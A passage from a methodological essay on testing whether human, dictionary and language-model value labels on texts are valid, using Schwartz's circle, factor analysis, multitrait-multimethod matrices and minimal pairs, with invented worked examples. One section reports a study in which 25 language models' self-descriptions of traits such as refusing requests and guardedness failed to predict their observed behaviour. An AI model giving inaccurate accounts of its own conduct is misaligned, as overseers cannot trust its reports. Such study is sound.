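The prediction applies more directly if the team adds up each author's labels over many texts. An author who often writes about helping friends should then write relatively little about status. But people write about what their job or forum requires, so their texts are an uneven sample of their priorities. *Value Faces* compares conversations, so it tests whether values that conflict across people also tend to displace one another across conversations. That is a reasonable extension of Schwartz's theory, but a labeller could be accurate even if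 the extension were false.

### Labellers who know the theory

Annotators who have studied the circle may unintentionally reproduce it in their labels. After giving a text a high score for power, they may hesitate to give it a high score for benevolence too. The language model in *Value Faces* could do the same, because its instructions described it as a psychology assistant specialised in Schwartz's theory and it rated all ten values in a single answer.

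Yeste and Rosso found some direct evidence of this effect. They had a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, label sentences twice, first given only the definitions of the values and then given a description of the circle as well. With the description, the labels fit the theory better, as the geometry cost fell from 0.5757 to 0.5633, but their accuracy against the reference labels also fell slightly, from 0.2430 to 0.2396.

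A language model may reproduce Schwartz's circle in its labels even when the instructions leave the circle out, because it can apply that structure to any text. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified a direction associated with each of Schwartz's ten values in the internal activity of language models. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and the values formed groups consistent with the theory.

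The labelling form can also create correlations between labels. Epstein and colleagues' annotators, for example, had to mark a broad group before rating the values in it. Suppose annotators mark a group on 30% of posts and, on those posts, toss a separate coin to decide whether to mark each of two values in the group. The two labels correlate at 0.41 only because both are absent whenever the group is unmarked.

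A team can prevent most of this by having different annotators rate different values. An annotator who sees only the definition of power, without its name or the theory's, can't adjust the power score to fit the benevolence score. With a language model, the team can ask about each value in a separate conversation. If the correlations still fall with distance around the circle, the labellers' knowledge of the circle is a less likely explanation, although the labellers may still be relying on tone or topic.

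### The circle in the wording of a questionnaire

The words people use for values may already be arranged in roughly a circle. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted each of the 57 items in Schwartz's revised questionnaire into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning in a language model. They did not use anyone's answers to the questionnaire.

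At first, almost all the embeddings looked similar because the items share so much ordinary language. The team therefore subtracted the average embedding from each one, much as researchers centre people's scores, and the missing negative correlations appeared. The team then compared the correlations among the nineteen values with those from human respondents. Across all 171 pairs, the two sets correlated at 0.74, so the wording accounted for about 55% of the variation in the human correlations. After rotation, the two dimensions of the map had congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human map.

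Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items for a value go together, averaged 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for people. By the usual statistics, then, the embeddings looked reliable and had a good circular structure, even though they were produced without anyone answering the questionnaire.

Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the questionnaire and the theory during training, but doubt that this matters much because they didn't tell the models their aim. Psychologists wrote the items to separate the values, so the wording is probably more orderly than everyday writing, and the circular pattern could be harder to recover from ordinary texts. Still, the result shows that a labeller could reproduce much of the expected pattern from associations between words, even if it couldn't tell whether a particular writer valued anything.

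A team can estimate how much its labels depend on wording by running the circle test on embeddings of the value definitions in its codebook. If the embeddings predict the correlations between labels as well as the theory does, finding the circle in the labels adds little evidence that they track values in the texts.

### Factor analysis of moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory predicts separate domains of concern instead of a circle, and researchers usually test it with confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved quantity, such as concern about care, that influences several answers. The researcher specifies in advance which answers depend on which factor. The software then estimates how strongly each answer depends on its factor, called the answer's loading, and how strongly the factors correlate. It also checks how well these estimates reproduce the observed correlations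 among the answers.

Suppose two questions about care have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. The model predicts that they correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a fairness question also has a loading of 0.6, and the care and fairness factors correlate at 0.5, the first care question should correlate with it at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21. If the observed correlation were instead 0.40, the factors would have to correlate at about 0.95 to reproduce it with the same loadings, and there would be little reason to treat them as separate.

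A good test of the predicted structure compares it with rival models. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, compared a five-factor model with three simpler ones. The first had a single moral factor, the second had one factor for care and fairness and another for the remaining three foundations, and the third had three factors based on autonomy, community and divinity.

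The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has done badly in such tests. One common measure, the comparative fit index, is the share of misfit that a model removes relative to a model in which the answers are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. In a *Correction* to their earlier paper, Zakharin and Bates (2024) report 0.824 for the five-factor model in a US online sample of 26,014 people and 0.829 in a national sample from New Zealand. The model fits the US sample well on another common measure, the root mean square error of approximation, so whether it fails depends partly on the measure.

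*Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports five studies with 11,496 participants in total. None of the earlier models fitted adequately. The best new model had seven foundations. It kept care and fairness, narrowed authority, and split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity into purity and sanctity. The model also needed broader factors, including one for a general tendency to agree with statements.

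Part of the misfit comes from the form of the questions. Some ask people to judge moral statements, and others ask how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed five samples with 464,229 people and found that the model fit much better once it allowed for these two kinds of question.

The 2023 revision of the questionnaire divides fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) reports support for this structure among 1,099 people. If a team's labels don't form five factors, the team may therefore have tested for a structure that people's own answers don't show either.

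Most text datasets couldn't support such a test anyway, because they have only one label per foundation. A factor needs several indicators, normally at least three. For care, annotators could separately record praise for kindness, condemnation of cruelty and concern about suffering. The team would also need to:

- have different annotators label different indicators, so that one person's idea of care doesn't tie them together;
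- add up labels over many texts by each author, since a single short text rarely contains several indicators;
- use methods suited to yes-or-no labels, and allow for texts by the same author being alike;
- include rival factors for topic and tone.

The last requirement matters because a factor shows only that labels vary together. If annotators treat the word "disgusting" as a sign of purity, as the Reddit corpus's coding guide might teach them to, several purity indicators would rise and fall with that word and could form a clear factor that had little to do with purity.

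### When labels fail or pass

Labels can fail a structural test because annotators misread the values, but random error alone can also cause this. If two values truly correlate at −0.40 and the labels for each have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be about −0.40 × √(0.25 × 0.25) = −0.10. In a small dataset, a correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from zero. The theory may also be wrong about the group being studied, or may not apply to the kind of text being labeled.

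The team can separate these explanations by giving the people who wrote the texts a values questionnaire. If their answers form the circle but the labels on their texts don't, the theory holds for these people, and the fault lies with the labels or with how the texts express values. The way the test fails can also help locate the fault. If only universalism is out of place, as in the ChatGPT study, the team should start by rereading the texts with that label.

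Labels that form the circle the theory predicts cannot be mostly random or all depend on one cue. If every label depended on how warm the text sounded, for example, the values would fall along a line from warm to cold. But forming the circle is weak evidence that each label has the right name. Suppose a labeller moved every label one step round the circle, marking benevolence texts as universalism, universalism texts as self-direction, and so on. Every label would be wrong, but all 45 distances between the ten values would stay the same, so the labels would fit the circle exactly as well as before.

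The test is also poor at detecting confusion between neighbouring values. If a labeller swapped benevolence and universalism on every text and got the other eight values right, the distances implied by its labels would still correlate at 0.90 with the correct ones. Such labels could decline with distance about as steadily as the ratings in *Value Faces*, even though the labeller had marked every donation to strangers as benevolence and every favour to a friend as universalism.

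## Separating the value from the method used to label it

The tests in the previous section used one labelling method at a time. When a single team labels texts for several values, every correlation between the labels reflects both the values and anything in the team's procedure that affects all the labels, such as a habit of giving long texts high scores. To separate the two, the team also has to measure the same values with a different method.

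*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the trait that researchers want to measure and a procedure for measuring it. Both contribute to variation in scores. The paper therefore recommends measuring at least two traits (values, in the case of value labels), each by at least two methods, and correlating every measure with every other in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

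They also place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two annotators who apply the same codebook to the same texts is close to the reliability end.

### Four criteria

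A matrix for value labels contains four kinds of correlation:

| Correlation between | Example | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, same method | Two panels' labels for benevolence | The value and the method |
| Same value, different methods | Crowd labels and questionnaire scores for benevolence | The value, and anything the methods share |
| Different values, same method | Crowd labels for benevolence and for power | A relation between the values, and the method |
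| Different values, different methods | Crowd labels for benevolence and questionnaire scores for power | A relation between the values, and anything the methods share |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria, which in terms of values are:

1. Measures of the same value by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different values by different methods.
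3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different values by the same method.
4. The values should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the team uses.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the second criterion, though they admit it seems too obvious to need stating. They expected most measures of individual differences to fail the third.

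A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive using classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, so a child rated as courteous usually got a high rating for honesty too. The ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The test was unreliable, which lowers these figures, but correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises them only to between 0.18 and 0.28. The classmates' ratings were quite reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89, but seem to have reflected mostly a general opinion of each child.

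### Benevolence, universalism and power by three methods

Suppose a team collects texts by 300 authors and scores each author for benevolence (B), universalism (U) and power (P) in three ways. Crowd workers label the texts, the team counts words that a dictionary links to each value, and the authors answer a values questionnaire. Each author then has nine scores. In the invented matrix below, the figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between different measures of the same value.

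| | Crowd B | Crowd U | Crowd P | Dictionary B | Dictionary U | Dictionary P | Questionnaire B | Questionnaire U | Questionnaire P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd B | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| Crowd U | 0.55 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
| Crowd P | 0.55 | 0.55 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| Dictionary B | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.05 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Dictionary U | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.55 | (0.80) | | | | |
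| Dictionary P | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.55 | 0.55 | (0.80) | | | |
| Questionnaire B | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.05 | (0.80) | | |
| Questionnaire U | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.55 | (0.80) | |
| Questionnaire P | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.55 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

For the crowd labels, 0.80 is the agreement between annotators, which a team would normally publish as its main evidence of quality.

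The labels meet the first criterion, since with 300 authors a correlation of 0.30 is clearly distinguishable from zero. They meet the second because 0.30 is higher than 0.05. But they fail the third in every case. An author's crowd score for benevolence predicts the same author's crowd score for power (0.55) better than it predicts their questionnaire score for benevolence (0.30).

The fourth criterion is met only trivially, because every pair of values correlates equally. Under Schwartz's theory, benevolence should be compatible with universalism and conflict with power.

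Campbell and Fiske estimate how much a method contributes by comparing the correlation between two traits measured by the same method with the correlation between those traits measured by different methods. Here the difference is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50, so the method contributes more to the scores than the value does, even though the crowd workers agree at 0.80.

### Splitting the variance

A factor model makes this reasoning explicit by treating each score as a sum:

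score = value + method + error

Suppose the total variance is 1 and the three methods have nothing in common. Two measures of benevolence by different methods share only the value part, so their correlation of 0.30 is the variance of that part. Two crowd annotators share both the value and the method, and their scores correlate at 0.80, so the method part has a variance of 0.50. Error makes up the remaining 0.20. Each crowd score therefore correlates with the value at √0.30, or about 0.55.

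This is the three-part model from earlier, with the method replacing the shared cue. The matrix adds correlations that help a team separate the parts.

Centring the scores by subtracting each author's average, as in the previous section, would remove the general method effect, which raises or lowers all three of an author's scores together. The correlation between measures of the same value would then rise to about 0.56. But centring can't remove a method effect that differs between values. If annotators mistake warm language for benevolence and forceful language for power, they share a different cue for each label. In the matrix, this would appear as reliability that neither the value nor the general method effect explains. For example, if the annotators agreed at 0.90 and the other correlations stayed the same, the extra 0.10 would be reliability of this kind.

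The model also assumed that the methods are unrelated. Without that assumption, it has four unknowns: the value's share of the variance (v), the method's share (m), the correlation between values (a), and the correlation between methods (b). The matrix supplies three equations:

- Same value, different methods: v + mb = 0.30
- Different values, same method: va + m = 0.55
- Different values, different methods: va + mb = 0.05

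With four unknowns and three equations, there is no unique solution. All of these fit the matrix exactly, apart from rounding:

| Value's share (v) | Method's share (m) | Correlation between values (a) | Correlation between methods (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.25 |

The reliabilities don't help to choose between the rows, because the two shares add up to 0.80 in every row. The last row is hard to believe, since authors with high crowd scores overall would have to get low scores from the other methods. If we rule out negative correlations between methods, the value's share is at most 0.30. It is lower if the methods are positively correlated, for instance because the crowd workers respond to the same words that the dictionary counts. Campbell and Fiske warn that a negative correlation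 between traits can hide a positive one between methods. That could easily happen here, since power should conflict with the other two values.

In real data, some measures depend more on their value or method than others do, which helps the model separate the two. A full model of nine measures estimates 24 loadings and correlations from 36 observed correlations. But if the loadings are nearly equal, very different solutions fit almost equally well. The estimates then change a lot from sample to sample, and an estimated error variance may even be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. Researchers can stabilize the estimates by fixing the correlations between methods at zero, but the results then depend on that assumption.

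Researchers can also keep Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but use better correlations. Marsh et al. (2026) extend the framework with latent correlations, which estimate the relations between the underlying factors and so are not weakened by random error. This is useful when one method is much noisier than another. For example, an unreliable dictionary would otherwise make the crowd labels seem to depend more on their method than they do.

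### What counts as a different method

All of this depends on the methods really being different. Changing the people or the software may leave most of the method in place:

| Two sources of labels | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams with one codebook | The texts, definitions, rules and labelling form | The annotators |
| Two language models with one prompt | The texts, definitions and form, and probably much of their training data | The model |
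| Crowd labels and a word dictionary | The texts | How each text becomes a score |
| Crowd labels and authors' questionnaires | The theory of the value | The information, the person judging and the form |

A second team that uses the same codebook will repeat any mistakes in it, and two language models given the same prompt will probably repeat any mistakes in the prompt. Agreement in either case is useful evidence that the result doesn't depend on one group of people or one model. But a team that entered both sets of labels in a multitrait-multimethod matrix as separate methods would mistake much of the method variance for variance in the value.

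Campbell and Fiske recommend using methods that researchers have no prior reason to think share method variance. Where this is impossible, they suggest varying the data source, the setting, the observers' role, and the scoring procedure. For value labels, a team could compare the values strangers infer from an author's public posts with those the author's friends report.

In their view, two clearly distinct methods are the minimum for showing convergence. Showing that a measure is distinct is harder, because researchers can only compare it with the traits they included. Benevolence labels may differ from power labels but still be indistinguishable from universalism labels, so a rigorous matrix should include the most similar values. The team could also add warmth of tone as if it were another value, and check whether the benevolence labels correlate more strongly with other measures of benevolence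 than with measures of warmth.

### Checking language models against human labels

Researchers who label texts with language models usually compare the labels with one other source. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight leading social science journals and found 27 in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those 27 papers contained 50 such tasks, most of which involved labelling data.

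| How researchers validated the measurements | Tasks out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with a reference measure of the same concept | 39 |
| Used human labels or survey answers as the reference | 30 |
| Used another computational method as the reference | 16 |
| Reported no validation | 8 |

The second and third rows overlap because some tasks had both kinds of reference. In 28 of the 42 tasks with any validation, researchers assessed only one kind of validity. For 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One study used 50 of its 68,000 posts as a reference sample.

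Comparison with human labels tests validity only to the extent that the human labels are valid. In the invented matrix, the value accounts for 0.30 of the variance in the crowd labels, the method for 0.50 and error for 0.20. Suppose one language model measures benevolence perfectly, while another reproduces everything repeatable in the crowd labels, including the effect of the method.

| | Correlation with the crowd labels | Correlation with benevolence |
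|---|---|---|
| Model that measures benevolence perfectly | √0.30 ≈ 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Model that imitates the crowd | √0.80 ≈ 0.89 | √(0.30/0.80) ≈ 0.61 |

A team that chose the model whose scores correlated more strongly with the crowd labels would choose the worse measure of benevolence. High agreement among the annotators makes this mistake harder to notice because it makes the labels look trustworthy. Desai and colleagues warn that relying only on such comparisons risks "laundering past poor conceptualizations and measurement choices into future systems".

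Comparing a model's labels with human labels is still useful. Poor agreement may mean that the model misunderstood the task, and close agreement is good evidence for the model's labels if the researcher has validated the human labels separately. But five papers, covering six tasks, didn't report how well their human annotators agreed. For eight tasks, researchers used off-the-shelf tools, such as word-counting software, as the reference, and for six of these they hadn't checked the tool on their own material.

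The review covers only the first papers of this kind in a few prominent journals, so practice elsewhere may differ. Two coders divided the papers, with one checking the other's work, and the review reports no agreement figure for their coding. However, most of the counts concern what a paper reports, which is easier to code than a value.

### Moral dictionaries and German manifestos

Word dictionaries are a common substitute for human labels. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) tested several against new annotations of six German parties' manifestos for the 2021 federal election. The annotations covered the sections on migration, culture and the media, about 17,900 words and punctuation marks. Two linguistics students marked every value, act or goal that a manifesto presented as moral or immoral. One marked 1,084 passages and the other 1,144. They often disagreed about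 where a passage began and ended. Only 45–48% of their passages matched exactly, but 75–80% overlapped.

Four trained coders then assigned moral foundations to the marked passages, with an alpha of 0.56. At least three coders agreed on a label for 79.7% of the passages, and the team kept those labels.

The dictionaries included the original Moral Foundations Dictionary of 295 words and word stems, two larger successors, and a dictionary for political texts, which has German and English versions. The team machine-translated the manifestos for the English dictionaries. It scored each foundation in each of the 18 combinations of party and topic, then correlated the scores from different sources.

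| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores from the two students' annotations | 0.79 to 0.98 across four foundations |
| English political dictionary and human scores | Significant for care, fairness and loyalty, but not authority |
| German political dictionary and human scores | Weakly significant for two of the four foundations |
| Original dictionary and its direct extension | Significant only for fairness and loyalty, out of five foundations |
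| German and English versions of the political dictionary | 0.81 for care, 0.73 for loyalty, 0.56 for fairness, 0.49 for authority, 0.41 for purity |

The human annotators found no purity in the manifestos, so the comparison covers only the other four foundations. No dictionary correlated significantly with the human scores for all four.

The team's examples help explain the poor match. The original dictionary gave the Greens high scores for authority because their manifesto contained words such as "legal" and "authorities", for example in a statement that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty. It also detected purity where parties were discussing sick pay for artists. The dictionaries also missed most phrases like "save the people", which expresses care. When the team divided each foundation's count by the number of moral words instead of by the length of the text, hardly any significant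 correlations remained. The scores therefore depend heavily on this choice of divisor, which Rehbein and colleagues say papers seldom discuss.

The paper concludes that dictionaries are not a valid way to study morality in text. Its examples support this conclusion better than its correlations do. With 18 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. The English political dictionary also did reasonably well on three moral foundations.

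The high correlations between the human scores are also weaker evidence of validity than they look. The two students marked passages separately, but both sets of scores appear to use the same foundation labels from the four coders. Even separate labels would have come from people given the same guidelines, so these correlations are evidence of reliability rather than validity. The study also analysed each foundation separately and did not correlate, for example, human scores for care with dictionary scores for loyalty, so it tests convergent but not discriminant validity.

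### Self-report and behaviour in 25 language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) covers more of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, although it concerns behavioural traits of language models instead of value labels on texts. Contreras wrote questionnaire items about habits such as refusing requests and adding unrequested detail. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, with Cronbach's alphas of at least 0.93.

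The study correlates these factors with the models' scores on a standard human personality questionnaire, in what Contreras calls a multitrait-multimethod matrix. None of the 25 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which suggests that the factors are not just familiar personality traits relabeled. However, both questionnaires ask the models to describe themselves on the same five-point scale, so the matrix covers several traits but hardly more than one method.

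The more informative test used the models' behaviour. Contreras gave the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for restaurant recommendations, and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all of the responses on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the average scores for the 25 models correlated.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
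|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to the human ratings. Those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, and after correcting for unreliability, the correlations for every trait except verbosity were still only between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. Guardedness is the clearest case. It had the most reliable human ratings, yet a model's description of its own caution didn't predict how cautious people found it.

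The question format also made a large difference. Besides responding to the statements, the same models answered multiple-choice questions about what they would do in a described situation. The two formats covered the same traits but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The results for responsiveness show how two automated methods can agree without matching human judgement. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, so a researcher who used only model judges might consider the questionnaire validated. Contreras points out that using several judges, or checking that they agree, doesn't remove biases they all have. The judges' ratings of verbosity, for example, correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p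 = 0.04), with no correction for multiple tests, so the responsiveness result needs replication.

The estimates for single traits are imprecise because there are only 25 models, several of them from the same developers. The average correlation of 0.09 is more precise (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The 0.51 correlation between people and model judges partly reflects agreement between two readers of the same responses, so it is closer to a measure of reliability than a comparison with a separate record of behaviour would be.

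### How much of a matrix exists for value labels

A brief literature search found no full multitrait-multimethod matrix for value labels on texts, though one may exist. When Campbell and Fiske looked for such matrices for psychological tests in 1959, they mostly found fragments, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one. Research on value labels has produced both kinds. Rehbein and colleagues analysed one foundation at a time with several methods, and the tests of Schwartz's circle correlated several values within one method.

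*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) comes closest to separating the value from the method used to label it. It scored blogs for Schwartz's ten values with a word dictionary and with a method based on language models, then correlated every score from one method with every score from the other. Measures of the same value correlated positively, as did most compatible values, while most opposing values correlated negatively.

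The theory predicts this pattern, but the correlations can be very small. For security, the two methods correlated at 0.09, which is less than 1% of shared variance. The dictionary's security score correlated more strongly with the other method's security score than with its scores for the nine other values, where the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.04. It therefore meets this half of the second criterion, but the 0.09 correlation is too low to satisfy the first in any useful sense. Both methods scored the same blogs, so some of this agreement could come from what the bloggers wrote about. To apply the third criterion, a reader would also need the correlations between values within each method. A third method that doesn't use the blogs would make the test much stronger.

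### When the methods measure different things

A team whose labels correlate at only 0.30 with a questionnaire could argue that the two measure different things. The labels describe the values expressed in a text, while the questionnaire measures the writer's own values. For example, a lawyer who writes about the rights of strangers every day at work may care most about her own family. Her texts would then score high on universalism and her questionnaire high on benevolence, and both scores could be accurate.

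The objection is reasonable, and Campbell and Fiske allow for it. They suggest three explanations for two methods failing to converge: neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing.

However, the distinction between expressed and held values explains only the 0.30 in the invented matrix, not why crowd scores for benevolence and power correlate at 0.55 when these values conflict in the theory. If the labels are good measures of expressed values, authors who express concern for their friends must also tend to express a desire for power over others. That might be true of some collections of texts, but the team would need to show it.

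In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that, strictly speaking, every way of measuring something defines a different concept. Campbell and Fiske rejected this for psychology as it stood when they wrote, and asked for some convergence between methods, though not a perfect match. If a team could always explain a low correlation by objecting that each method measures a different construct, no result could count against its labels. The team should therefore decide before collecting the data whether the labels are about texts or authors, and how strongly it expects the methods to correlate.

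If the labels are about texts, the team needs a second method that also measures what texts express. It could ask a separate group of readers to compare texts in pairs and choose the one that puts more weight on the welfare of people close to the writer. These readers would not be shown the codebook or the word "benevolence". They would see the same texts as the crowd, so a warm tone might mislead them too. But if their choices correlated poorly with the crowd labels, it would be hard to attribute this to the difference between expressed and held values.

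## Changing one feature of a text to see whether the label follows

If a team suspects that a warm tone sways its annotators, it can change only the tone of a text and see whether the label changes. It can also change a feature that matters under the theory, such as whether the helper knows the person being helped. Two texts that differ in one controlled feature form a minimal pair. A valid label should change if and only if the edit changes the value that the text expresses.

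Agreement can't replace this test. The two annotators from an earlier section who marked every warm text as benevolence had a kappa of 1. If a team rewrote one of those texts in a curt tone, both annotators would drop the label and their kappa would still be 1, but the team would see that the label had followed tone rather than benevolence.

### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

Linguists use minimal pairs to find out which sounds distinguish words. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, so the difference between those sounds matters in English. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general method for labelled datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They worried that language models do well on tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence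 follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does follow. A model can therefore rule out that answer from those words alone.

Their remedy is the contrast set, a group of slightly edited versions of a test item, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. Researchers who knew the material well wrote such sets for ten datasets. The table shows how models did on three of those datasets. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every version right, including the original.

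| Task | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on edited items | Sets with consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence about two pictures true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Is the answer to a question yes or no? | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The edits hadn't simply made the items harder. On the film reviews, people who hadn't written the edits scored 93.9% on the edited versions and 94.3% on the originals, though on one of the four datasets checked this way they scored 6.8 points lower on the edited versions.

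Consistency is also the better measure for value labels. In pairs where the label should change, an annotator who marks everything "benevolence" gets half the versions right but no pair entirely right.

Gardner and colleagues took the correct answers as known and tested models against them. A team testing its annotators or codebook has to get the expected answers from the theory instead.

### Writing and checking a pair

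For a label such as benevolence, the procedure has six steps:

1. The team names the feature, and cites the passage in the theory that makes it relevant or irrelevant. It does this before seeing any labels, so that it can't choose features on which the annotators happen to do well.
2. It takes a text from its own dataset and edits that feature. Texts invented from scratch may be unlike the ones the label is for.
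3. It matches the two versions in length, sentence structure and vocabulary, so that these can't explain a change of label.
4. It shows the versions to people who don't know the purpose of the edit, and asks them about the intended feature and about likely side effects, such as warmth or how believable the story is.
5. It randomly assigns each annotator one version of each pair, mixed with ordinary texts. Someone who saw both versions could easily guess what the team had changed and adjust their answers.
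6. It calculates how often the label changes as expected, and separately how often it stays as expected.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits themselves, because crowd workers may not grasp which distinctions the dataset is meant to capture. Most of their own edits took one to three minutes each. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, since the edits would then target that model's quirks. A team that already knows which texts confuse its annotators has the same problem, because its edits would target those annotators' quirks.

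### Six pairs for benevolence and care

The table gives six invented pairs, with the edited words in bold. The last two columns show whether the label applies to each version, first under Schwartz's definition of benevolence and then under the care foundation.

| Feature changed | The two versions | Benevolence | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Dan drove his sister to the clinic because he **was worried about her** / **wanted her parking permit**. | Yes → No | Yes → No |
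| Beneficiary | Dan took food to **his brother** / **a stranger**, who had lost everything in the flood. | Yes → No | Yes → Yes |
| Actual help | Dan patched his mother's roof to keep her dry, **and it worked** / **but it leaked**. | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes |
| Warmth of tone | I fetched your prescription, Mum, you **lovely** / **grumpy** old thing. | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes |
| Actor's name | **Emma** / **Fatima** sat up all night with her feverish son. | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes |
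| The word "care" | The museum takes **care** / **pains** to dust its vases every week. | No → No | No → No |

Only the beneficiary pair distinguishes the two constructs. Replacing the brother with a stranger should change a "benevolence" label to "universalism" but leave a "care" label unchanged.

The expected labels for the roof example are right only if the team is labelling the value expressed in the text. Dan's aim is the same in both versions, so the label should stay the same. If the team were labelling whether the act did any good, the label should change. If a team can't say which result it expects, it hasn't decided what it is labelling.

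If every annotator marks any attempt to help someone as benevolence, they will agree perfectly and give the expected labels on four of the six pairs. But they will fail both pairs on which the label should change, because driving a sister to the clinic and feeding a stranger are help regardless of the motive or who benefits. The team should therefore report results for pairs on which the label should change separately from results for pairs on which it should stay the same. It also needs more pairs like the museum one, where the value is absent from both versions, because an annotator who marks everything "benevolence" passes the pairs on help, tone and name.

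### Labels that change by accident

Labels sometimes change even when the edit has no effect. If each annotator gives the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two annotators will label the same text differently 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If labels also differ on 18% of the pairs in which only the actor's name was changed, there is no sign that the name matters. Comparing the majority labels of two panels of five would cut this rate to about 2%. Either way, the team needs a baseline, which it can get by giving both groups of annotators some of the same unedited texts.

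*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had language models judge 2,939 dilemmas before and after various edits. The dilemmas came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Superficial changes to the wording altered 7.5% of the verdicts, but the models also disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of dilemmas when they judged the same text again, so the 7.5% may not be an effect of the edits. Rewriting a dilemma from another point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts, which is well above that baseline.

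### Moral pairs with non-moral controls

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) has the most carefully built set of moral minimal pairs among the studies discussed here, though it tests components inside language models rather than value labels on texts. Researchers had called such components "moral" because they reacted differently to moral and neutral text. A team might similarly call a label "care" because annotators apply it to stories of cruelty and not to weather reports. In both cases, something other than the moral content could explain the difference.

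The team wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard. Some pairs are moral, some call for judging a person's conduct or work by another standard, and some are descriptive and involve no judgement of anyone's conduct.

| Standard | Better version / worse version |
|---|---|
| Moral | **Comforting** / **Mocking** a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | **Inspecting** / **Forgetting** the tent before the first camping trip |
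| Etiquette | **Greeting** / **Avoiding** the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | **Trimming** / **Hacking** the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | **Verifying** / **Trusting** a surprising statistic before citing it |

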